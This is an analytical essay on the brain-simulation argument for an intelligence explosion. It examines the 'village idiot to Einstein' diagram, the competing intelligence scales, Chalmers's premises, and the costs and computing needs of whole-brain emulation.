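# The brain-simulation argument for an intelligence explosion and the gap between village idiot and Einstein

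## The argument and its premises

The brain-simulation argument for an intelligence explosion is an argument about how fast machines will overtake people. It begins with the idea that a computer could do the work of a brain. Machines of that kind would climb slowly through the abilities of animals until they matched the least able humans. They would then pass the most able humans almost at once, and keep rising. The best-known picture of the argument is a horizontal line with four marks on it, for a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein, and the last two marks nearly touch. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, published that picture in 2008. (The phrase "village idiot" is a dated insult, and it survives only because it names the argument.)

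An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which machines improve machine intelligence, so that each gain makes the next come sooner. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity would also beat them at designing machines, and its successors would far exceed human intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes explicit that the process repeats, which Good left implicit. The first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the intelligence explosion from two related terms. The singularity is the hypothesised end state, the intelligence explosion is the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement is the mechanism that drives it.

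Good's reasoning does not depend on brains, and brain simulation is one of several accounts of how an intelligence explosion might start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. In the mechanism it describes, AI systems take over the work of AI research.

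Takeoff is AI's progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A "fast" takeoff has no agreed length. In his 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes a fast takeoff as lasting days or weeks and a slow one as lasting decades. In his example of a moderate takeoff, machines are still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 and far beyond Einstein in 2066. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a possible "explosive" transition from artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth) to superintelligence, and links it to systems that improve themselves without human help. A takeoff could also be fast without self-improvement if the range from the least able human to the most able is short, which is the possibility behind Yudkowsky's picture.

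A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. A simulation's fidelity is the level of biological detail it reproduces. A low-fidelity model might represent each neuron as a simple switch, while a high-fidelity one might simulate the chemistry at every junction between neurons. Emulation entered the debate chiefly as one possible route to AI.

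### The 2008 essay

Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* is mainly about why a person should choose ideals greater than any human who has lived, not about forecasting. It opens with the diagrams to correct the reader's sense of proportion.

The first diagram is a line with the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right. Yudkowsky calls this a parochial view, but a natural one for humans, who deal socially only with one another. In the second diagram, the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left, and the rest of the line is unmarked. He writes that the distance between the two humans is "tiny, in the space of brain designs", and that a chimpanzee could not tell them apart. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had some minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky likens to tweaks to an engine, but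 nothing comparable to what separates either man from a chimpanzee.

The list of shared brain parts proves little on its own, since a mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum. The argument depends mainly on the comparison with the chimpanzee, which concerns design distance, or how much two minds differ in the design of their brains. Performance distance is how much two minds differ in what they can do, and it need not be proportional to design distance, just as a small change to an engine can make a car much faster or make no difference.

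Yudkowsky had already heard an objection to the diagram from Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, at the Singularity Summit, a one-day meeting at Stanford University in May 2006. According to Yudkowsky, quoting from memory two years later, Hofstadter looked at the diagram, said that it seemed wrong to him, and added, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." *Is the singularity near?* (2006), an attendee's account from that summer, does not mention the exchange. It describes Hofstadter's talk as a plea for much more rigorous discussion of the whole subject.

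Yudkowsky says that the remark left him speechless, and he attributes this to a cultural gap. He associated the right-hand side of the line with things like a "Jupiter Brain", a hypothetical planet-sized computer he had read about at age twelve. He admits that reasoning from science fiction is a fallacy. He also relays an observation by Carl Shulman, another writer on the future of AI, that some academics seem to have a third scale in mind. That scale runs at even intervals from the mouse through the chimpanzee, the village idiot, the average human, the college professor and the "transhuman" to Einstein.

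This reply does not really answer the objection. The essay claims that there is a great deal of room above Einstein on the line, and that the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the gap between the chimpanzee and the village idiot. Yudkowsky defends only the first claim against Hofstadter. A planet-sized computer, or Jupiter Brain, may well belong far to the right, but that is no evidence of how the marks on the left should be spaced. Hofstadter could accept its place there and still hold that Einstein stood further from the village idiot than the village idiot stood from a chimpanzee, if he was thinking of what each of them could understand. The spacing on the left is what matters for estimating how long machines will take to cross the human range (the span of ability from the least to the most able humans, on a stated task or measure).

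### Five premises

Spelled out in full, the argument runs:

1. A brain's work can be computed.
2. Simulations of rising fidelity will climb through animal levels of ability to the human level.
3. Human brains are nearly alike, so the human range is narrow.
4. Progress will therefore cross the human range quickly.
5. Nothing stops it there.

This chain combines premises from several authors. The 2008 essay states only the third premise outright. It gives no dates and does not discuss simulations or how long anything would take to build.

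Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that a brain's work can be computed, because they take the brain to be a physical system that processes information. This means only that the computation is possible in principle, and it could still need more processing power, or more knowledge of living brains, than anybody has.

The climb through animal levels draws on the literature about emulation. At least two people besides Yudkowsky had discussed simulated brains in arguments about takeoff. A collected debate by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues includes the chapters "Emulations Go Foom" by the economist Robin Hanson ("foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff) and "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" by Shulman. The premise requires not only that emulation is possible, but also that early, crude simulations perform like simple animals and later, finer ones perform like people. A crude simulation of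 a human brain might instead do nothing useful.

The third premise, from Yudkowsky's essay, is about how far apart two brains are in design, while the fourth is about how many years engineers will need to get from one to the other. The fourth follows from the third only if engineering effort corresponds to design distance. The clearest statement of the result is an image from a book chapter on AI and global risk that Yudkowsky also published in 2008. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) restates it. An "AI arrow" creeps up the scale of intelligence past mice and chimpanzees, while people go on calling the machines dumb because they cannot speak fluently or write scientific papers. Then the arrow crosses from "infra-idiot to ultra-Einstein" in about a month.

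Besides its forecast, that passage includes the psychological claim that everything below the human range looks equally stupid to us, so even steady progress would feel like a sudden jump at the end. One can accept this claim and still reject the forecast of a month. Alexander also used the two diagrams to warn about timelines in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), where he began to doubt the inference. He wrote that the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial beside the gap between mice and chimpanzees on any objective measure, including neuron counts, brain structure and "performance on various tasks". Hofstadter would have disputed the last of these. Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance.

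"Nothing stops it there" can mean two things. The weaker claim is that human ability is not an upper limit, so machines that reach it will keep improving at the same pace as before. The stronger claim, and the only one of the two that leads to an intelligence explosion, is that machines of about human ability will start to improve themselves and progress will speed up.

Alexander's FAQ gives a worked example of the ambitious version. An AI starts on 1 January making forty breakthroughs in AI research a year, about one every nine days, and each breakthrough makes it about 10 percent faster. By early March it makes one every three days, by 20 March one a day, and late on 29 March one a second. These dates roughly fit a wait that shrinks by a tenth each time. Waits of 9 days, 8.1 days, 7.3 days and so on add up to 9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 90 days, so in theory the AI would make an unlimited number of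 breakthroughs in its first three months.

The arithmetic is right, but it rests on a large assumption, that every breakthrough takes the same amount of thinking as the one before. If each took about 11 percent more, the added difficulty would cancel the added speed, and the machine would make one breakthrough every nine days forever. Chan and colleagues put such diminishing returns first among the frictions that could hold back an intelligence explosion, and they point out that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. Alexander called the feedback loop one more possibility to worry about and did not claim it was certain. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) described a set of open questions about the returns a mind gets from using its intelligence to become more intelligent.

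The computer scientist Toby Walsh denies that the human level is a tipping point. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he describes human intelligence as one point on a spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human, with nothing special about it. He asks which human level a machine would have to exceed before runaway growth began, and whether even a superhuman machine could set it off. His denial counts against the ambitious meaning but supports the modest one, since progress is unlikely to stop at a level that has nothing special about it. The choice of human level matters a good deal if the range of human intelligence is wide. If the range is narrow, a machine that has passed the least intelligent person will soon pass everyone, and the exact threshold hardly affects the date. Much of the argument's force therefore depends on how wide the human range is.

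### Alexander's two scales

Alexander's FAQ puts numbers on that width, which makes it possible to see what the argument depends on. He imagines a stretched version of IQ and warns in capital letters that real IQ does not work this way. On his first scale (scale A), a rat scores 10, a chimpanzee 30, the village idiot 60, an average human 100 and Einstein 200. He supposes that computers match a rat in 2020 and gain two points a year. He then objects to this scale on evolutionary grounds and offers another (scale B), with a flatworm at 10, a rat at 30, a chimpanzee at 60, the village idiot at 90, an average human at 98 and Einstein at 100. He keeps the same starting date and rate of gain.

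The dates below follow from those assumptions. They match Alexander's for scale B. For scale A, his dates from the chimpanzee onward (2035, 2050, 2070 and 2120) are each five years too late, as if computers had been at 0 in 2020 instead of at 10, the rat's level.

| Level | Score on A | Year on A | Score on B | Year on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| Chimpanzee | 30 | 2030 | 60 | 2035 |
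| Village idiot | 60 | 2045 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2065 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2115 | 100 | 2055 |

The time to cross the human range is the difference between the top and bottom scores, divided by the rate. On scale A that is (200 − 60) ÷ 2 = 70 years. On scale B it is (100 − 90) ÷ 2 = 5 years. The step from chimpanzee to village idiot is 30 points and takes 15 years on both scales. The error in the printed dates does not affect the 70-year figure, because it shifts both ends of the interval by the same amount.

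In both cases, the machines start in the same year at the same animal's level and gain the same number of points each year. The difference between 70 years and 5 comes entirely from the scores Alexander gave humans.

The rate of progress depends on the scale, so "two points a year" describes a different history on each one. For a machine that improves steadily on one scale, the next table gives its average speed on the other, in points per year.

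| Step | Steady on B, measured on A | Steady on A, measured on B |
|---|---|---|
| Rat to chimpanzee | 1.3 | 3 |
| Chimpanzee to village idiot | 2 | 2 |
| Village idiot to average human | 10 | 0.4 |
| Average human to Einstein | 100 | 0.04 |

If a machine improves steadily on scale B, its progress on scale A appears to speed up fiftyfold as soon as it reaches human level, even without any feedback. Steady improvement on scale A, plotted on scale B, appears to stall just below Einstein. Assuming steady progress along either scale therefore determines how long the machine will take to get from village idiot to Einstein. That assumption needs its own support, some reason to think that engineers advance evenly on this scale and unevenly on the other.

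Alexander's reason for preferring scale B is how long each step took to evolve. Evolution took about fifty million years, with major redesigns of several brain structures, to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees. It took about five million years, with very minor changes, to get from chimpanzees to humans. Getting from the average human to Einstein took no further evolution, because Einstein was a product of ordinary variation. If engineering effort resembles evolutionary effort, this favours a narrow human range, but it doesn't produce the scores on scale B. The scale gives 30 points to the fifty million years between rat and chimpanzee. At that rate, five million years should be worth 3 points, but Alexander gives 30 to the step from chimpanzee to village idiot. If machine progress strictly followed evolutionary time, machines would go from chimpanzee to human in eighteen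 months and cross the human range instantly. Scale B looks like a compromise between how brains evolved and how differently animals and people behave, and the five-year figure depends on that compromise.

Even so, five years is only a moderate takeoff by Alexander's definitions. To get to days or weeks, he adds assumptions, including the feedback loop and the possibility of moving a human-level program onto a computer two hundred times more powerful. A narrow human range would shorten the warning people get, but it would not by itself produce the month in the image of the AI arrow.

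Both scales also give every mind a single score. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a recent philosophy paper, proposes a nonlinear model of AI intelligence. Under this model, we could not infer anything about an AI's broad capacities from an excellent IQ test result, and some glaring errors would not rule out outstanding general intelligence. A machine could then surpass Einstein at one task while falling short of the village idiot at another, and the time it takes to cross the human range would have to be measured separately for each task.

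## The three uses of brain emulation in the argument

Brain emulation has three uses in this argument. First, it serves as an existence proof for the first premise, because if a software copy of a brain would think as the original does, then a machine can compute human thought. Second, it is one way people might build human-level machines. Third, it offers a way past the human level, because people could run an emulation faster than a brain, copy it and edit it. A problem with emulation can rule out one of these uses without affecting another.

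### An existence proof

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the case for an intelligence explosion as a chain of premises, so that opponents would have to say which one they denied. His "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. The argument runs:

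1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, though Chalmers thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

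The step from AI to AI+ covers the upper part of the human range, from the average person to beyond Einstein. Chalmers allows decades for this step and does not infer it from the similarity of human brains. Someone could accept his whole argument and still agree with Hofstadter about where Einstein belongs on the line.

Emulation supports only the claim that there will be AI. Chalmers reasons that the brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it before long, and that if we do, there will be AI. He calls the brain a machine because every organ of the body appears to consist of parts that follow physical laws. He thinks we will be able to emulate it because a computer can in principle simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes. The last step follows almost directly from the definition of emulation.

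Critics have attacked each step. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that they are mechanical, so an artificial system might use them too. John Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulation might lack a mind even if it worked. Chalmers sets their objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. He gives more weight to the view that something nonphysical helps to run the brain,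 though he sees little evidence for it.

If emulation proved impossible in practice, because no scanner could read a brain finely enough or no computer could hold the result, the existence proof would be only slightly weaker. It rests on the fact that living brains are physical systems that produce human thought, which would still be true. Chalmers's own version would be weakened more, because it combines that fact with a forecast about what engineers will manage to do.

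A delay would hardly matter even to Chalmers. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, he allowed until the end of this century to simulate individual cells and their connections, another century for whatever else inside neurons matters, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

Chalmers had a second argument for human-level AI. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. In the reply he relied mainly on emulation and gave this argument a secondary role, partly because of an objection from Shulman and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). The objection is that intelligence might evolve only by extraordinary luck, and anyone able to ask about it would have to live on a planet where it had evolved. Our own existence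 would then be poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Chalmers thought this worry had some force.

Even a perfect existence proof would show only that machines could reach the human range, not how long they would stay within it.

### Who expected emulations to come first

Most of the argument's main proponents did not commit themselves to the view that emulations would arrive before other human-level machines. They should have expected that order if the argument rested on emulation as the route to human-level machines.

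In the 2008 exchange published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson called emulation the AI scenario he understood best and analyzed its economics. He argued that nobody would fund an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success while it cost a trillion dollars, but that dozens of groups would try once the price fell below a billion. The first team to succeed would have made its emulation as detailed as its budget allowed, to get one that could hold a conversation. It would then take shortcuts to make the emulation cheaper, checking at each step that it stayed sane. Hanson expected the first savings, of several orders of magnitude, to be easy and later ones to be hard. He doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead of its rivals.

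Emulations would go on sale when they cost less than the wages of the people they could replace, and the economy would settle into a faster rate of growth. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) reports Hanson's estimate that the economy would double every month, or possibly every week, after superhuman intelligence arrives. The scenario in the debate, however, relies mostly on cheap and plentiful labour and does not require a mind cleverer than a person's.

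Hanson told his critics that he had deliberately left every other kind of machine intelligence out of this scenario. In a research proposal to Open Philanthropy, he listed emulation as one of three ways AI might first reach human ability. The other two were a steady accumulation of software tools and a breakthrough in the design of minds. He proposed to spend three years on the software tools scenario.

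Yudkowsky did not count emulations as AI. In a comment on Hanson's chapter, he wrote that they belonged to "the modified-human family", with the usual human weaknesses, including a tendency for people who seemed nice at first to go slowly insane. He described Hanson's future as "more of the same but faster" and distinguished it from an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. The AI arrow in his other 2008 essay therefore does not depend on brain simulations of rising fidelity, and refuting emulation would not refute his forecast.

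Shulman's takeoff scenario did rely on emulation, but he saw emulation partly as a bridge to designed AI. He asked Hanson to imagine emulations that could study for a hundred years in eight hours of ordinary time, then split into a million copies running at a thousand times human speed. He asked whether they could really fail to write a superhuman AI by hand within a month. Studying at that pace requires a speed-up of about 110,000 times, and the copies would do about 83 million years of work in the month.

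Bostrom's book treats emulation as one of five paths to superintelligence. The others are artificial intelligence, biological enhancement of people, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. In 2014 he thought that several of these paths should eventually lead to superintelligence and that nobody knew which would do so first. Because he identified several paths, the failure of any one would make superintelligence less likely without ruling it out.

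Of these authors, only Hanson and Shulman described a takeoff driven by emulation, each in one scenario. Chalmers used emulation to argue that human-level AI was coming, and mentioned artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming as other ways to produce such AI.

### What the emulation route would do to the human range

A project that can emulate one person can emulate another with the same scanner and software, because human brains are so alike in structure. Designed AI lacks this advantage. Neither Hanson nor Shulman expected projects to begin with the village idiot. Hanson thought firms would choose people for their sanity as emulations and their earning power, and Shulman imagined a government scanning loyal, highly intelligent experts.

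With brain emulation, the narrowness of the human range in design does lead to a quick crossing. Once a scanner worked, scanning a gifted volunteer would take machines from below human ability to the top of the human range, however wide that range is in performance. The crossing is quick because emulation copies a finished mind. Engineers designing a mind from scratch would not be copying one, so they would need another reason to expect an equally quick crossing.

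The route to human brain emulation also passes through simpler brains. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on the speed of a takeoff, reports his view that it is hard to judge now how difficult further progress towards emulation will be, but that this would become much clearer once someone had emulated an insect. Another summary in the series, *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, adds that the amount of warning depends on whether scanning, hardware or modelling is ready last. If hardware is last, the first emulations will probably be slow and expensive, and people will have time to react. If scanning is last, the first working emulation could run fast and in many copies from the start, because hardware would already be plentiful.

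If emulation proves impossible, developers can't cross the human range quickly by choosing whom to emulate. The second premise, about simulations that climb through animal levels, would also need rewriting for designed machines, which might not pass through stages resembling a mouse or a chimpanzee. If emulation is possible but arrives late, other kinds of human-level machines may already exist, and emulation will not have affected when they crossed the human range.

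### Why a better emulation is not a better mind

Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ relies on an extendible method, his term for a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is his example of a method that is not extendible, because it produces human-level intelligence but better sex does not produce geniuses. He says emulation is not obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it more faithful to the original brain.

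Adding detail to a brain simulation increases its intelligence only until it behaves as the original brain would. A perfect emulation of Einstein is as clever as Einstein, so machines would need something other than greater fidelity to surpass him. The progress described in the second premise of the brain-simulation argument therefore cannot simply continue into the fifth.

Chalmers had made the same point in a talk a year earlier. According to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), he "rejected the idea of brain emulation as the path to super intelligent AI" and proposed evolving programs in a simulation instead. The report in The New Atlantis says his reason was that an intelligence explosion requires an extendible method. His position in the paper is milder than "rejected" suggests. He says that emulation might speed up the path to AI+ because people could run emulated brains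 on faster hardware or in large clusters, modify them to make them more intelligent, or study them to learn how cognition works. He insists only that emulation would need help from some other method.

He expected that help to come easily, since programmers can usually improve a program and researchers can usually improve a learning algorithm. Walsh objected in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that learning algorithms had not improved especially quickly or easily, and that learning a task well does not teach a system how to learn better.

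### Running a mind faster

Speed is the simplest proposed way to go further. A mind that runs at *k* times real time does *k* years of thinking in a year. The figures in the table are for a mind that thinks around the clock.

| Speed-up (*k*) | Thinking in an hour | Thinking in an eight-hour day | Thinking in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 minutes | 48 minutes | 5 weeks |
| 10 | 10 hours | 3.3 days | 10 years |
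| 1,000 | 6 weeks | 11 months | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 | 14 months | 9 years | 10,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | 114 years | 913 years | 1 million years |

The first row is there because *k* may not be greater than 1. James Miller, another contributor to the 2008 debate, suggested that the first emulation might take ten seconds to think as much as a person does in one.

Bostrom calls a mind that is like a human's but much faster a speed superintelligence, and his simplest example is an emulation on fast hardware. In a passage that the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces, an emulation at ten thousand times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed it does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. Both figures fit the table. He also describes how the world would look from inside such a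 mind. At a speed-up of ten thousand, a dropped teacup would take hours to reach the carpet. (For a fall of one metre, an hour and a quarter is nearer the mark.)

The main weakness of speed, which the teacup illustrates, is that a fast mind still has to wait for everything that happens outside it. If a project needs *t* years of thinking and *w* years of waiting for experiments to finish or parts to arrive, a mind sped up *k* times completes it in *w* + *t*/*k* years. With nine years of thinking, one year of waiting and *k* = 10,000, the thinking takes about eight hours but the project still takes a year, so the gain is roughly tenfold. Raising *k* to a million saves almost no more time. A sped-up mind might finish a thesis in pure mathematics in an afternoon, but a thesis that followed mice through their lives would still take at least as long as the mice lived.

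Waiting for hardware also alters the most extreme forecast about speed. Chalmers quotes a calculation that Yudkowsky published in 1996 and later abandoned. If computing speed doubles every two years of research and machines start doing the research, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because the researchers now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, speed would become infinite within four years if physics allowed it. But if each new generation of hardware also takes a fixed six months to build, the gaps between doublings shrink towards six months instead of zero. Speed still grows extremely fast, eventually doubling about twice a year, but it never becomes infinite.

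Chalmers calls this process a "speed explosion" and regards it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion. Hutter takes the distinction further by considering an agent in an environment. If both speed up by the same factor, nothing changes for the agent except that the world outside the environment, if the agent can see it, appears to slow down. People there would seem slower but no dumber. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation but receives less new information per hour of its own thought, so its decisions become better reasoned but less well informed. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information, however long they think about it.

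### The fast-thinking dog

Walsh illustrates the objection to speed with an idea adapted from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He adds that human intelligence depends on many years of experience and training, and it is not at all clear that a higher clock speed can replace them. Hutter agrees that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and says the same of dogs and worms.

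The obvious reply is that an emulated human, unlike a dog, can already learn chess, prove theorems and design computer chips, so extra time would be useful to it. An emulation of a trained adult would also keep that person's years of experience. In his reply, Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second as much as the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He thinks the difference between that being and us would be at least as great as the difference between a human and a dog, even if nobody had found a better way of thinking.

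His example is more extreme than it may seem. Five years contain about 158 million seconds, so to finish the work in one second, hundreds of copies working together would each need to run about 158 million times faster, and a single mind would need a speed-up in the tens of billions. The project also had to build enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking could not have built them in a second.

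Still, I. J. Good's kind of machine would not have to be that fast to matter, and the reply succeeds against Walsh for any emulation of a capable researcher. But speed cannot raise simulations through the animal levels, because a mouse emulation running at a million times normal speed still has only a mouse's abilities. Within the human range, whether speed narrows the gap between the village idiot and Einstein depends on the task. Given a subjective century, an emulation of the least able person might overtake Einstein at long division but get no closer to general relativity.

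Hutter concedes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, because some algorithms give better answers when they have more computing power. Chalmers suggests separating improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms, then stipulating which count as gains in intelligence. This settles what "intelligence" means here, but the forecast still depends on whether the work is limited by time or by ideas.

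### Copying and editing

Copying helps with a different problem, the shortage of experts. Training one human expert takes decades, but a team with one good emulation could have a million experts as soon as it had the hardware to run them. These copies would be less useful than a single mind running a million times faster. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same series of reading-group discussions of Bostrom's book, points out that someone looking up a fact at ten times normal speed finishes in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel are only a bit faster than one. Groups benefit from varied knowledge and approaches, but copies of a single person would start out without that variety.

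Shulman's chapter in the debate has a small model of what copying could do for research on emulation itself. Let *s* be the stock of knowledge about emulation design, measured in years of research. Let *h* be the amount of hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then *h* × *e* researchers are at work, and knowledge grows at the rate

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*).

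The feedback comes from *e*, which rises with *s* as the researchers find more efficient ways to run themselves. Shulman thought that a project could get enough hardware to run tens or hundreds of millions of "Einsteins and von Neumanns", and that a tenfold increase in *h* could turn steady growth into an explosion.

The equation does not quite support that last step. Shulman holds *h* fixed in the short run, and a constant *h* only sets the pace. With ten times the hardware, the team goes through the same history in a tenth of the time. The shape of that history depends on *e*:

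- If *e* grows with the square root of *s*, the number of emulated researchers rises in a straight line.
- If *e* grows in proportion to *s*, the number doubles at regular intervals.
- If *e* grows with the square of *s*, the number becomes infinite in a finite time.

More hardware cannot turn one of these cases into another. It could still compress decades of progress into a few years, fast enough to alarm most people, but showing that a true explosion would occur requires evidence about the returns to research. Hanson objected to the chapter on different grounds, denying that the first team to make emulations would necessarily be best at improving them, since others with money could invest in research too. Shulman and Yudkowsky answered that the leader would have the cheapest researchers.

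Editing is the only one of the three techniques that would make an emulated mind itself cleverer, and it is also the least certain. Koene (2011), writing as an advocate of emulation, argues that emulation would give full access to every operation underlying a mind's functions, so people could experiment with gradual changes to its capabilities and even to what it finds rewarding. Yudkowsky, however, thought that nobody could easily modify brain software without already having superhuman intelligence. Chalmers himself says that brute force could produce an emulation "without much theoretical understanding", which implies that the first people to build one might have access to its operations without understanding them well.

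Hanson expected engineers to make emulations cheaper by several orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could do that without driving the emulations insane would also know enough to upgrade them. Hanson answered that he was measuring the savings against the first emulation, which would probably carry far more detail than it needed. If he was right, engineers could remove much of that detail without learning how to improve what remained.

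If brain emulation is impossible or comes late, this route past the human level is closed or delayed. But the owners of any human-level program, even one not based on a brain, could still run it on faster hardware and start each copy with everything the original had learned. They would lose the assurance, which a scan of a person provides, that the mind they were copying could already do whatever that person could.

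## What it takes to simulate a brain, and what a partial simulation can do

The second premise of the brain-simulation argument is that as simulations become more faithful, their abilities will rise through animal levels to the human level. To judge this premise, we need to know what simulating a brain involves and what a partial simulation can do.

Researchers in the field use "emulation" strictly. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the original by any means, and an emulation only if it does so through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation that is not an emulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could copy the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory missing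 from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so building an emulation requires examining the brain itself.

### From tissue to a running model

To scan a dead brain, technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope sharp enough to show individual synapses, the junctions between neurons. Cutting destroys the brain, so nobody can go back for anything the scan missed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images would take up about one exabyte (a million terabytes) for a mouse brain and 2,000 to 2,800 times that for a human brain.

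Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but little of their chemistry, such as which receptors sit at a synapse. That chemistry affects how strongly one neuron influences another. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until light microscopes can resolve the synapses, and it preserves labels that mark particular molecules.

The next step is to trace the connectome. Software follows each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. In a sample of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, about a millionth of the brain, reviewers had fully corrected only 104 neurons out of roughly 16,000 cells. Expert reviewers spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron. At that pace, correcting every neuron in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours.

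Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. For the mouse, which has about 70 million neurons, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million, and human proofreading would add $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer software has since cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging for volumes of about a cubic millimetre. If this held for a whole mouse brain, the total would fall from billions of dollars to hundreds of millions. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

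Even with a complete connectome, modellers still need to know how easily each neuron fires, how strong each synapse is and how quickly it responds. They can adjust these values until the model matches recordings from a living brain, but no one has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once. The closest attempts cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons, mostly at rates too slow to catch individual spikes (the brief electrical pulses that most neurons use as signals). In mice, the largest recordings cover about a million neurons, or around 1 percent of the brain.

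Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording whole mammalian brains will remain extremely difficult. They propose learning to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry in small animals, where researchers can check the predictions, and then applying the same rules to larger brains. This may be hard, as an experiment they describe shows. Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in a worm's head and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

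Learning is even harder to capture. Synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes or hours, and the brain adds and removes them over days and weeks. Microscopy that destroys the tissue records each synapse only once, so it can't show how that synapse would have changed. Most models therefore leave out long-term learning and keep the wiring fixed.

Once the model runs, researchers can check it in two main ways. They can compare its activity with recordings they did not use to build it, or connect it to a simulated body and see whether the body behaves like the animal's. The field has no agreed standard for either check, so it is hard to say how close any model is to being an emulation.

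### Levels of detail and the computing power they need

The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends mainly on how much biological detail the simulation includes. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), which Zanichelli and colleagues revisit, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from broad functional modules down to quantum mechanics. They estimated the computing power needed to simulate a human brain in real time at eight of those levels.

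| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spiking network | Firing of each neuron and strength of each connection | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical currents in each part of each neuron | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 |
| Proteome | Also the amounts of each protein | 10^26 |
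| States of protein complexes | Also the form that groups of proteins are in | 10^27 |
| Distribution of protein complexes | Also where those groups are in the cell | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | The random behaviour of each molecule | 10^43 |

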